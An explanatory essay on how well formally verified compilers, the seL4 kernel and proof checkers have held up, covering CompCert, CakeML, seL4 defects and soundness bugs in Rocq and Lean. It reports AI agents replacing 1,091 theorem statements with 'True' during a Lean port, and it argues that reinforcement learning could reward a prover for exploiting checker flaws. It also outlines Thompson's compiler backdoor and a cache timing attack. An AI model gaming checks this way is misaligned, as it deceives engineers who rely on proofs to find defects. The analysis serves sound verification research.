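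Partly in response, Leroy extended the proved part of CompCert to cover C's integer conversions. The team then tested the development version of early 2011 for about six CPU-years (equivalent to one processor running for six years) and found no wrong-code errors. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found none. They also found none of the optimiser bugs that they had found in every other compiler.

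Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so six CPU-years of testing without finding an error provide no evidence about how CompCert handles those features.

### How much a clean test shows

John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1 with heavy use of inlining, a newly added optimisation that copies a function's code into the places that call it. He found no miscompilations. If each program has an independent chance *p* of exposing a bug, the chance of a million clean results is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about three in a million. So a run like this can show that failures are rare on programs of this kind, but can't rule them out.

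Regehr's reference compilers did almost as well as CompCert. With optimisation turned off, GCC and Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, together miscompiled one of the first million programs and none of the second million. CompCert's advantage was that it made no detectable mistakes even while optimising its output.

A more recent test shows even more clearly that unverified compilers can pass random testing. In early 2026, Regehr tested an unverified C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude (Regehr, 2026). Someone else had already found that it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 from a second generator, YARPGen. Regehr asked another AI system, Codex, to repair each bug that YARPGen exposed. After 11 repairs, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs from each generator found no more bugs. He still had no doubt that the compiler contained other basic bugs in parts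 of C that the generators don't use. The compiler also does no serious optimisation, and he says the vast majority of the bugs that random testing finds in production compilers are in their optimisers.

The absence of optimiser bugs in CompCert is more informative than its clean totals, because simple compilers can pass these tests without proofs. This has been much harder for optimising compilers, and researchers still find many bugs in them. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) reported 66 compiler bugs, nearly half of them miscompilations. *FeatureFuzz* (January 2026) reported 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM after 72 hours of testing. Most of these were crashes in the front end, and only 48 came from programs that compile, so they matter less for this comparison than silent miscompilations.

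### Bugs found in CompCert since 2011

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed CompCert's later bugs, including those in two research versions, and concluded, "None of the problems found were in the verified parts of CompCert." Most were in the unproved code at the end of compilation, which expands compound instructions and prints the assembly. For example, CompCert printed some rarely used multiply-and-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. On four processor types, its code for copying a block of memory could also reuse a register that was still needed, which produced faulty programs with no error message. CompCert's *Release 3.10* (2021) lists the fix. Monniaux and Boulmé thought that ordinary, systematic testing would deal with most such bugs, and added that researchers have paid more attention to theoretically interesting gaps, which had caused no known bugs.

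Researchers found two earlier bugs, closer to the proved code, in CompCert 2.4 while extending its proof to programs whose files are compiled separately. In the first, a program set a variable to 1, changed it to 0 through a pointer defined in another file, and printed the variable added to itself. It printed 2 instead of 0 because an optimisation relied on an analysis that was wrong for programs split across files. The theorem did not yet cover such programs. The second bug affected programs that defined a function with the same name as one of CompCert's internal helper routines. Converting 5.0 to an integer could then give 3. The proof had assumed a false axiom about the helper routines. Rocq had checked both proofs correctly, so whether these count as bugs in the "verified parts" depends on whether those parts include a proof's assumptions.

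Mistakes in a specification can also go unnoticed because they do no harm at first. CompCert's 2019 release notes describe two errors in its models of PowerPC and x86 processors. The generated code was right, but the developers had proved it correct "against the wrong specification". Monniaux and Boulmé found that some models also failed to list every register that an instruction overwrites. CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that stored needed values there, proved it correct, and ended up with a compiler that produced faulty programs.

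The most recent repairs are similar. CompCert 3.16, from September 2025, mainly corrected how the front end reads unusual C code. The release notes for version 3.17, from February 2026, list fixes for errors in the front end's treatment of `switch` statements, in arithmetic done during compilation, and in instructions for 64-bit ARM processors that used unsupported forms of memory address.

Monniaux and Boulmé put the number of bugs in CompCert releases "many orders of magnitude below" that of ordinary compilers, although CompCert is also smaller and has far fewer users. Aircraft makers have started to rely on CompCert's record. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), it was qualified at the beginning of 2026 for use on critical software in a computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, developers of such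 software could use their choice of compiler as part of the evidence required for certification.

### Compilers that hide tampering

CompCert itself has to be compiled. Rocq converts most of it into the programming language OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler produces the executable. A fault in either step could make CompCert misbehave despite its proof.

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how an attacker could exploit this kind of dependence. Yallop (2026), in *Bootstrapping*, a lecture for Cambridge students, sets out the attack in steps:

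1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that it recognises the program that checks passwords and adds a secret way in.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both changes into it.
3. The attacker compiles this altered compiler and installs it.
4. The attacker removes both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of the compiler or the password program will find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler doesn't help, because the installed version puts both changes back. *Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018) points out that a different compiler could also have been tampered with. It proposes writing a tiny first program by hand in machine code and building every later tool from it.

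CakeML is a programming language based on Standard ML, with a compiler that researchers verified in the proof assistant HOL4. Its proof extends further than CompCert's at both ends, starting at the text of the source program and ending at the numbers that make up the machine code. Myreen (2021) says in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* that for some programs the proofs extend to the hardware.

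The CakeML team also had the compiler compile itself inside HOL4. There the compiler is a mathematical function, which can be called *compile*. HOL4 works out the value of this function for the compiler's own source code, *p*, by applying rules of logic. The result is a theorem of the form

*compile*(*p*) = *b*

where *b* is a long list of bytes. The team had already proved that *compile* translates every program correctly, so *b* must behave as *p* does, and *p* carries out *compile*. The bytes in *b* are therefore a working compiler with a proof of their own. If they added a secret way in to a password program, their output would differ from what *compile* gives, and the theorem would be false.

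No existing compiler translates CakeML's source code in this process, so a tampered compiler can't pass its changes on in the way Thompson described. But the CakeML developers build HOL4 with Poly/ML, an ordinary compiler for Standard ML. A tampered Poly/ML could make HOL4 accept a false theorem, or save different bytes from those in the theorem. People who suspect this can repeat the process with other tools on another machine and compare the bytes. They still have to trust that an attacker hasn't compromised both setups, so CakeML makes Thompson's attack much harder but doesn't rule it out.

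CakeML also shares some of CompCert's weaknesses. Monniaux and Boulmé report that CakeML's MIPS-64 version had a problem like CompCert's problem with the 16-bit PowerPC field.

### What the proofs cost

The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years, spread over five years. Of its 42,000 lines of Rocq, about 6,000 were the compiler, 4,000 defined the languages and 32,000 were proof, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler (Donaldson, 2026, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*). Donaldson moved from formal verification to random testing partly because proofs were so hard to scale.

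Users of verified compilers give up some speed in the compiled programs. On a range of benchmarks, CompCert's output runs about twice as fast as GCC's without optimisation, but about 10% slower than GCC's at its first optimisation level, and GCC has higher levels. The gap is wider for programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic, because CompCert does not yet optimise loops. Users give up less in language coverage. CompCert accepts nearly all of C, apart from a few features such as arrays whose length is set at run time. CakeML covers a large part of Standard ML, but far less existing software is written in Standard ML than in C.

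AI systems have recently reduced the time needed to write these proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude to prove one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language, correct. Claude wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours. People guided it but wrote none of the proof. Experts had needed several months for a similar proof, which Claude used as a template.

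Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, moved CompCert's entire proved core, by then about 149,000 lines, from Rocq to Lean. One expert directing many AI agents did this in about six weeks. The first audit found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove, and that Lean had accepted the files. The agents restored the statements before starting on most of the proofs. The Lean version leaves the same stages unproved as the original.

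Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent 24 hours to improve the Lean version's optimisations. The agent kept the correctness theorem intact, and 29 small test programs ran 11.7% faster when compiled with the improved version than with the original CompCert.

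## Has a verified operating-system kernel held up?

An operating-system kernel decides which program runs next and what memory each program may use. It has full control of the machine, so one mistake in it can crash the computer or let one program read another's data. Heiser (2026) points out that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. By the rule of thumb he cites, 1 to 3 bugs per thousand lines, they would contain tens of thousands of bugs.

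seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves out everything that can run without full privileges. Device drivers, for example, run as ordinary programs. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, and it ran about as fast as comparable microkernels without proofs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented what they believed was the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

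Programs on seL4 need a capability for almost everything they do. A capability is a permission that the kernel records and that programs cannot forge. Suppose a car runs an audio player and a brake controller on the same processor. If the designer gives the audio player capabilities only for the speakers and its own memory, the kernel blocks it from writing to the brake controller's memory, even if an attacker takes over the audio player.

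### From security properties to machine code

The proof is a chain of refinements:

behaviours of the machine code ⊆ behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours of the specification

The specification describes what each request to the kernel does, including how programs encode the request in binary. The design adds the data structures and algorithms. For example, a specification might allow the kernel to run any program that is ready. The design could then have the kernel run the first one in a queue, and the C code could store the queue as a list in which each entry points to the entries before and after it.

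Most of the work in the proof concerns invariants. One invariant for this list would be that every backward pointer leads to the right entry. Adding an entry briefly breaks the invariant, because the kernel changes several pointers one at a time. The proof must show that the kernel restores the invariant before any other code relies on it, and that no unrelated code overwrites a pointer. About 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concerned preserving invariants.

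The team designed the kernel to make such proofs manageable. It runs on one processor and mostly ignores interruptions while handling a request. If it could pause halfway through, the proof would have to cover everything that might happen during the pause. Several processors running kernel code at once would constantly create the same problem, so the team left that for later. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, is now extending the proofs to a simpler arrangement in which each processor core runs its own copy of the kernel.

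The developers wrote the design as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, tested it with real programs on simulated hardware, and translated it automatically into Isabelle. They then rewrote it by hand in C, because Haskell's supporting software is much larger than the kernel and would have been hard to verify.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team extended the chain of proof in both directions. At the lower end, they connected the C code to the machine code by translation validation. At the upper end, they proved security properties of the specification. The most important are integrity (a program cannot change data without permission) and confidentiality (it cannot learn information without permission).

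The security properties matter partly because the specification is so long. It has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code, which lends some support to the old complaint that a formal specification is just another program. A security property, such as the rule that no program can change another's data without permission, is much easier to judge. The developers also test verified code to check whether the specification matches what they intended.

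These properties still depend on how people set up the system. Integrity cannot protect two programs from each other if the designer has let each write to the other's memory. Until 2026, confidentiality was even more restrictive, because users had to fix each group of programs' share of processor time when building the kernel and could not change it while the system ran. Proofcraft has since proved a version that lets users load a schedule at startup and switch between schedules later.

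What has been proved also differs between configurations (combinations of processor type and features). The developers finished the machine-code proof for RISC-V, an open processor design, in 2021. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, called it the first such proof for any 64-bit processor type. Proofcraft did not complete the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors until August 2026.

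### What the proof cost and what it found

The team found 160 bugs in the C code while proving it correct, and testing and early use had revealed only 16 of them. Most of the bugs were ordinary slips, such as typing errors, misreadings of the design and code that someone had forgotten to update. Many could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The team made these mistakes even though its members were competent, worked carefully on a small program and knew they would have to prove it correct.

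People often say that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (Heiser, 2025) corrects both figures. People wrote 165,000 of the lines, and tools generated the rest. About 11 person-years went into seL4 itself, and much of the remaining time went into general material that other projects can reuse, such as theorems about the fixed-size numbers that processors work with. By 2014, after the security and machine-code work, the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

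Heiser also objects to comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code, because a weak specification is easier to prove. He cites research by Matichuk and colleagues (2015), who found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. On that rule, doubling a specification quadruples the proof. His figures for three verified systems allow a rough check:

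| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 |

seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, so the rule predicts a proof about 8.3 times as long, or 200,000 lines. The actual proof is 165,000 lines. For CertiKOS, the same calculation predicts 16,000 lines, about a sixth of the actual number. Three systems are too few to show whether the rule holds, and Heiser himself warns against reading much into them.

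If the rule is even roughly right, verifying a large kernel in one piece would take far more work than human provers could realistically do. Dividing a system into *k* independent parts of equal size would in theory cut the work to 1/*k*, since each part would need only 1/*k*² of the original effort. Heiser thinks this would hardly help with seL4. Its designers had already moved everything they could separate out of the kernel, and in what remains "almost everything is connected to everything else".

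### What the proof takes for granted

seL4's developers publish a list of the proof's assumptions. The main ones are:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines of Arm assembly, and a similar amount for other processor types, handle entering and leaving the kernel and controlling the hardware directly. The proof assumes that they are right.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines load the kernel and set up its first state. The proof begins after they have finished. The team once proved an earlier version of this code correct against a detailed, executable description.
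- **Caches and address translation.** A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. The processor also keeps a table of recent translations from the addresses programs use to the places where the data is stored. The kernel has to clear or update both at the right times, and the proof assumes that it does so correctly and that this has no other effect on the kernel.
- **Devices that write to memory directly.** A network card can place incoming data in memory without involving the processor. If its driver gives it the wrong address, it may overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes either that there are no such devices or that they behave, so engineers have to verify their drivers too.
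- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof covers information that the kernel stores, but not information that a program can gain by measuring how long something takes.

Address translation also affects the kernel's own use of memory. The developers assumed that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and proved the conditions they thought this required. But Isabelle cannot check whether they thought of every condition. They write that "you have to trust us" here, and acknowledge that there is room for human error.

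The developers say people have thoroughly reviewed the unproved code. They advise anyone worried about a mistake in the proof to worry about the assumptions first.

### Leaks that the model cannot represent

The developers know that the assumption about timing is false. Ordinary access to memory changes the state of the processor, and this affects how long later operations take, as Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

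1. The attacker's program fills part of a cache with its own data.
2. The victim's program runs and loads some of its data into the same cache, pushing some of the attacker's data out.
3. The attacker's program reads its data again and times each read. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the victim used.

If the victim's use of memory depends on a secret key, an attacker can learn something about the key from these times. The attacker never reads the victim's memory, so the kernel's access controls don't prevent the attack. The integrity proof remains true. The confidentiality proof does too, because its model of the processor leaves out time.

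Heiser discusses an attack of this kind called GoFetch, which researchers demonstrated on Apple's M1 chips. To save time, these chips fetch data that a program is likely to need next. If a value in memory looks like an address, the chip may fetch whatever is stored at that address. The researchers gave an encryption program carefully chosen inputs and watched the cache to see whether the chip had fetched anything. From this they worked out bits of the secret key. Other researchers had shown two years earlier that this feature could disclose the contents of memory, but according to Heiser, Apple did not seem to care.

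Heiser's group has a general defence called time protection. The kernel gives each group of programs its own portion of any cache that can be divided, and resets everything else when it switches between groups. In their tests, dividing the cache closed the channel that GoFetch uses. But they found that current processors can't reset all the remaining state, so no kernel can provide complete protection on them. Researchers at ETH Zurich gave an open-source RISC-V processor an instruction that resets this state, which Heiser says was easy and cheap. Chip makers could therefore fix much of the problem, but seL4's programmers can't fix it alone.

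### Seventeen years of defects

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the kernel's verified code since the proof was completed in July 2009. That code is now about 10,000 lines long. At 1 to 3 bugs per thousand lines, ordinary code of that size would have 10 to 30 bugs. The kernel has been in real products for over a decade, and its developers run hundreds of tests on every change, so a lack of use or testing does not explain the result.

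The same developers also maintain configurations that nobody has verified, and these provide a useful comparison. They have fewer defects than normal software, according to the Foundation, but they do have some. The release notes since 2024 describe several serious ones:

| Version | Date | Problem | Affected configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | July 2024 | Crash from using an empty pointer | Unverified: Arm, several cores with virtual machines |
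| 13.0.0 | July 2024 | Crash during a cache operation | Unverified: 64-bit Arm |
| 14.0.0 | November 2025 | Crash from faulty record-keeping for virtual processors | Unverified: x86 with virtual machines |
| 16.0.0 | July 2026 | Attacker's code runs with full privileges | Unverified: 64-bit x86 with virtual machines |
| 16.0.0 | July 2026 | Crash during a cache operation | Some verified: 32-bit Arm |
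| 16.0.0 | July 2026 | One program can overwrite another's register value | Some verified: Arm with virtual machines |

In the first problem, recorded in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), the kernel tried to use a null pointer, which points to nothing. The Foundation's page *What the Proof Implies* lists this among the common mistakes that cannot occur in verified configurations if the proof's assumptions hold. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) records that the record-keeping fault was present in releases from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, before an outside engineer, Mathieu Mirmont, reported and fixed it.

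The comparison is uncontrolled, because most of these faults involve virtual machines or several cores, which are harder to program than the rest of the kernel and may have had less testing. But the same people wrote the verified and unverified code for the same project, so a difference in general competence is unlikely to explain why all the known defects are in the unverified code.

The most serious fault in version 16.0.0 affected x86 computers that run several operating systems in virtual machines, a configuration that no proof covered. Each virtual machine has a monitor, an ordinary program that manages it. A malicious monitor, together with the operating system inside its virtual machine, could make the processor fail to start the virtual machine. The kernel would then jump to an address of the attacker's choice and run the code there with full privileges.

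One of the two faults that reached verified configurations let a program crash the whole system, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). A program could obtain a capability for a page of memory, make the page accessible, and then remove the table that made it accessible, while keeping the capability. If the program then requested a cache operation on the page, the kernel failed to check whether the page was still accessible, and the resulting processor error caused the crash. The fault existed in every earlier version. Systems built with the project's two standard toolkits did not give their components the permissions needed to trigger it, but other systems could grant those permissions.

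In the other case, the kernel mishandled a processor register when it switched between programs. An operating system running in a virtual machine could write to this register at the wrong moment and change a value that another operating system was about to read. The Foundation rated this fault medium and the crash critical.

The Foundation can report no defects in verified code, even though a verified configuration could crash, because the theorem was valid but one of its premises was false. In 2009 Klein and colleagues listed "the kernel will never crash" among the properties their proof established, but they assumed that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour. This is true if the kernel uses those operations correctly. In the affected configurations it did not, so the premise was false there for 17 years.

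As with CompCert's false axiom, whether this counts as a defect in verified code depends partly on how one classifies defects. The Foundation attributes the crash to an assumption, and its published list of assumptions had always included cache management. The distinction would matter little to someone whose system crashed. A proof would also have caught the missing check if the model had included the conditions under which a cache operation fails. The record therefore supports a narrower claim than "no bugs since 2009". Nobody has found an error in what the proofs cover, and the failures found so far come from the unproved parts. The Foundation itself reports small defects in every class of code and hardware behaviour that the proofs assume to be correct.

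Extending the proofs has continued to reveal mistakes. In June 2026 Proofcraft finished the first correctness proof for a configuration that lets critical and less critical tasks safely share a processor. The proof was for RISC-V, and the company then began adapting it to 64-bit Arm. These proofs exposed some of the faults that the developers fixed in version 16.0.0. That release also changed two default settings for Arm processors to match those used in verified builds. Before then, someone who accepted the defaults could have built a kernel that differed from the proved one.

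### The audit of 2026

The next release, 17.0.0, followed a search for faults outside the proofs. The developers say in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* that they concentrated on unverified configurations and on code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. They thank Anthropic for reporting "a number of these issues" and recommend that users upgrade because some of the fixes affect security. The announcement is undated but came after the 64-bit Arm confidentiality proof was completed on 21 August 2026.

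In their announcement, the developers do not say how many issues there were or how Anthropic found them. They do say that the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel "that the formal proofs do not make guarantees about", which implies that none of the reported faults contradicted a proof.

This is encouraging, but the evidence would be stronger if the auditors had spent equal effort on the verified code, since people who look mainly outside the proofs will find most of their bugs there. Still, capable attackers have an incentive to find a flaw in the verified code, and Anthropic's tools are powerful enough that it is notable none has turned up. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) describes how an unreleased model found a way to run code remotely on Linux machines without any action by their users.

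### Attacking a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already arranged a more direct test through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which paid researchers to build vehicles that could resist hackers. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4, worked with Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Galois and the University of Minnesota to protect autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles. One of the aircraft was Boeing's Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

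The engineers divided the helicopter's software into compartments and used seL4 to keep them apart. Slides by Heiser (2017) show the same approach in a vehicle. The kernel confines Linux, the camera and the Wi-Fi software, which are marked as untrusted, to a compartment away from the radio and the connection to the vehicle's controls. This did not require proving anything about Linux. Some researchers hope to contain AI components in much the same way.

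DARPA then gave a team of professional hackers access to one of the less critical compartments and six weeks to reach the flight-control software. They could disrupt that compartment, but they could not get out of it or interfere with the helicopter's operation.

The trial tested the property that seL4's integrity proof covers, under conditions that favoured the attackers. But the engineers had changed both the layout of the software and the kernel beneath it, so the result does not show how much of the protection came from the proof. A carefully divided system on a good unverified microkernel might also have survived six weeks. The hackers were also trying to take control of a helicopter rather than searching for any flaw at all. The cache fault that could crash 32-bit Arm systems was in the kernel during the trial and remained there for about another decade.

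## How often do proof checkers accept false proofs?

The proofs about CompCert and seL4 are worth little if Rocq and Isabelle accept false proofs. A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a proof checker accept a false statement. Researchers usually demonstrate one by getting the checker to accept a proof of False, proof assistants' name for a statement that can never be true. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, distinguishes soundness bugs from proofs of False that start from contradictory assumptions. Every checker accepts those proofs, and the mistake is in the author's assumptions.

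Anyone who can prove False can prove everything else too. Suppose a flaw lets an author prove some statement P and also its opposite. Any other statement Q then follows:

1. P. (accepted because of the flaw)
2. Not P. (accepted because of the flaw)
3. P or Q. (from line 1, since "or" needs only one true side)
4. Q. (from line 3, since line 2 rules out P)

A flawed checker might accept a proof that a program never reveals the secret key when the program does reveal it. Proofs that don't use the flaw are as good as before, but the checker's approval no longer distinguishes them from proofs that do. Developers therefore have to repair the checker and recheck the old proofs.

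### The record before 2026

Sozeau and colleagues estimated in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq. In 2024, the Rocq developers' own list, *critical-bugs.md*, had 49 fixed bugs and 6 open ones going back to version 8.0 in 2004, or nearly three a year. Not all of them lead to a proof of False. Some only made a command omit something when it listed a proof's assumptions, and others never reached a stable release.

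Nineteen of the 49 fixed bugs were in code that evaluates expressions. A checker needs such code to confirm, for example, that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number, and Rocq has several fast evaluators because some proofs contain enormous calculations. One of them could confuse two alternatives in a type with more than 256. Another could translate two different names into the same OCaml name, which a proof could use to equate True with False. Rocq's separate checking program, coqchk, leaves out the fast evaluators, and 16 of the 19 bugs did not affect it.

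Some of the bugs lasted for years. Rocq sorts types into levels to prevent paradoxes like the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. In May 2006, a new feature introduced a flaw in how Rocq tracked these levels. The developers fixed one form of the flaw in 2011, a more general form in August 2019, and another variant that November.

Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described one in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015). Isabelle rejected circular definitions of constants but didn't detect circles that passed through the definition of a type. A user could therefore define a constant that was true exactly when it was false. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on his blog Machine Logic, Isabelle's creator, Paulson, writes that, for all he knows, someone will discover "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow. Lean had no known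 soundness bugs until its developers rewrote it as Lean 4. They added features to make the checker faster, including special treatment of large numbers, and these additions introduced some soundness bugs.

Many entries in the Rocq list give the risk of someone triggering the bug by chance, often as "unlikely". Rating bugs this way made sense when people wrote the proofs, because someone verifying a compiler is not trying to fool the checker. They would do harm only if they hit the bug by accident, in a way that justified a wrong translation, and then failed to notice anything odd.

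### Asking an AI system to break the checkers

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin tested proof checkers against a prover that was trying to fool them. He had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False, with hints from experts and about 72 hours of compute. It found seven in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official checker, but two in nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself.

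The hints for Rocq were more precise than those for Lean, so the scores of seven and zero are not a fair comparison of the two systems. The zero was also weak evidence that Lean's official checker was sound. By the end of August its developers had fixed eight soundness bugs, several of which were probably already there in March.

Security researchers have begun to register such bugs the way they register security holes in web browsers. VulnCheck's advisory *rocq prover before guard checker accepts fixpoint* credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding a flaw in the part of Rocq that checks whether functions finish. Rocq treats a proof as a kind of program, so a program meant to return a proof of False could pass as one by running forever and never returning anything. Rocq must therefore reject functions that might not finish, but the check missed some of the ways a function can call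 itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* records a different flaw in Rocq versions up to 9.2.0. The checker kept two copies of one setting, which could differ, so a safety check could be off while Rocq reported that it was on.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any whole number above zero eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist who had helped to build CakeML, published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did a copy of nanoda that was a week out of date.

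Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The Lean team proposed a fix an hour later. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in a forum post, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug concerned types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. The official checker rewrites these definitions into a simpler form. If the outer type never used one of its parameters, that parameter disappeared in the rewriting before anything had checked it, so an author could put nonsense there. Lean's normal input language would have caught this, so a program could reach the flaw only by sending the definition straight to the checker.

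nanoda did check that parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. It failed to verify a name in expressions that pick one component out of a larger value. The nonsense that the official checker never looked at was of a kind that the old nanoda allowed. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its developers had fixed it about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both discoveries came when they did because models had become strong enough to make them.

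De Moura commented that "This is going to keep happening", because AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

### Eight soundness bugs in a month

The Collatz bug was the second that Lean's developers fixed that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who had help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, with discovering an earlier one. To exploit the earlier bug, a hostile program had to run in the same process as the checker, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. Lean's developers advise people who receive proofs from strangers to use comparator, a tool that separately rechecks the finished proof. Comparator would have caught an exploit of the earlier bug, but *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that it did not protect against the Collatz bug.

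The developers then reviewed the checker more thoroughly. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three further soundness bugs, along with several precautionary changes. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another three, found with the company's unreleased models, and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixes them.

| Fixed on | Flaw | What could still catch a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A definition could contain a variable that nothing had introduced | comparator |
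| 28 July | Part of a definition escaped checking | Up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | A fault in how Lean divides code into modules | comparator |
| 10 August | The checker failed to recognise that some types might be propositions | nanoda |
| 10 August | An author's names could clash with names that the checker makes up | comparator |
| 21 August | Stored answers made a result depend on earlier questions | nanoda |
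| 21 August | A test answered "no" when it should have stopped with an error | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted the computer's memory | nanoda |

The bug with stored answers shows how subtle these flaws can be. The checker often has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Its method never wrongly answers "yes", but it sometimes misses an equality. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the checker grouped expressions it had found equal, so after the first two questions it would answer "yes" to the third as well. All of these answers were correct, but other parts of the checker relied on the same question always getting the same answer. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of False.

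According to *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three bugs Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input and don't endanger people who check only their own ordinary code. The developers also made the checker examine some definitions that it generates itself and previously accepted without checking. They limited the size of the numbers it calculates with, and now require a newer version of its arithmetic library because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

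In March de Moura said that every earlier bug in the official checker had been caught by at least one independent checker. That still seems to hold, but only narrowly. The Collatz bug also affected lean4lean, though an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. The August bug fooled nanoda, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not share it. Someone who relied on a single extra checker could have been deceived in one case or the other, depending on which checker they chose and when they had last updated it.

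Proof authors can also make Lean rely on more than its checker. Anthropic had recently announced a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean when the security company Trail of Bits published an invalid proof of a few lines in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The short proof used an option that lets compiled code carry out a calculation and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. For one operation on text, the compiled code gave a different answer from the mathematical definition, and the two answers together produced a contradiction. The checker itself worked correctly, and Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem showed the extra one.

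### Provers that search for a flaw

A person who submits wrong proofs is very unlikely to hit a soundness bug. If each wrong proof has a chance *q* of triggering one, then *N* of them have a chance of

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

which is close to *Nq* when *Nq* is small. Suppose *q* is one in a billion. A team that submits 10,000 wrong proofs over several years has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a false theorem. An AI system that submits 100 million has a chance of about 9.5%.

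This still assumes that the system makes its mistakes at random. A system that learns from each rejection can move towards whatever comes closest to being accepted, so *q* rises over time. This can happen without any wish to deceive, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If the system is rewarded when the checker accepts a proof, training will favour exploiting a soundness bug as much as writing a real proof, and more so when the bug is easier to find.

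A prover that can exploit a soundness bug would also hide the defects that engineers use verification to find. Suppose engineers want proofs that 100 programs are correct, and 10 of the programs have defects. A prover that doesn't exploit the bug succeeds with 90 and fails with 10, and the failures lead the engineers to the defects, as happened with TimSort. If the prover exploits the bug, the checker also accepts false proofs for the 10 defective programs, and the engineers have no failures to investigate.

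The checker's term in the three-term bound is itself a product:

P(*C*) = P(a flaw exists) × P(the prover finds and uses it, if it exists)

The second factor is close to zero for human authors, so Rocq's bugs did little to weaken the case for CompCert. It may approach 1 for a strong enough search, and the checker's term then approaches the probability that a flaw exists. After the summer of 2026, it would be hard to argue that this probability is low for Lean's official checker on its own.

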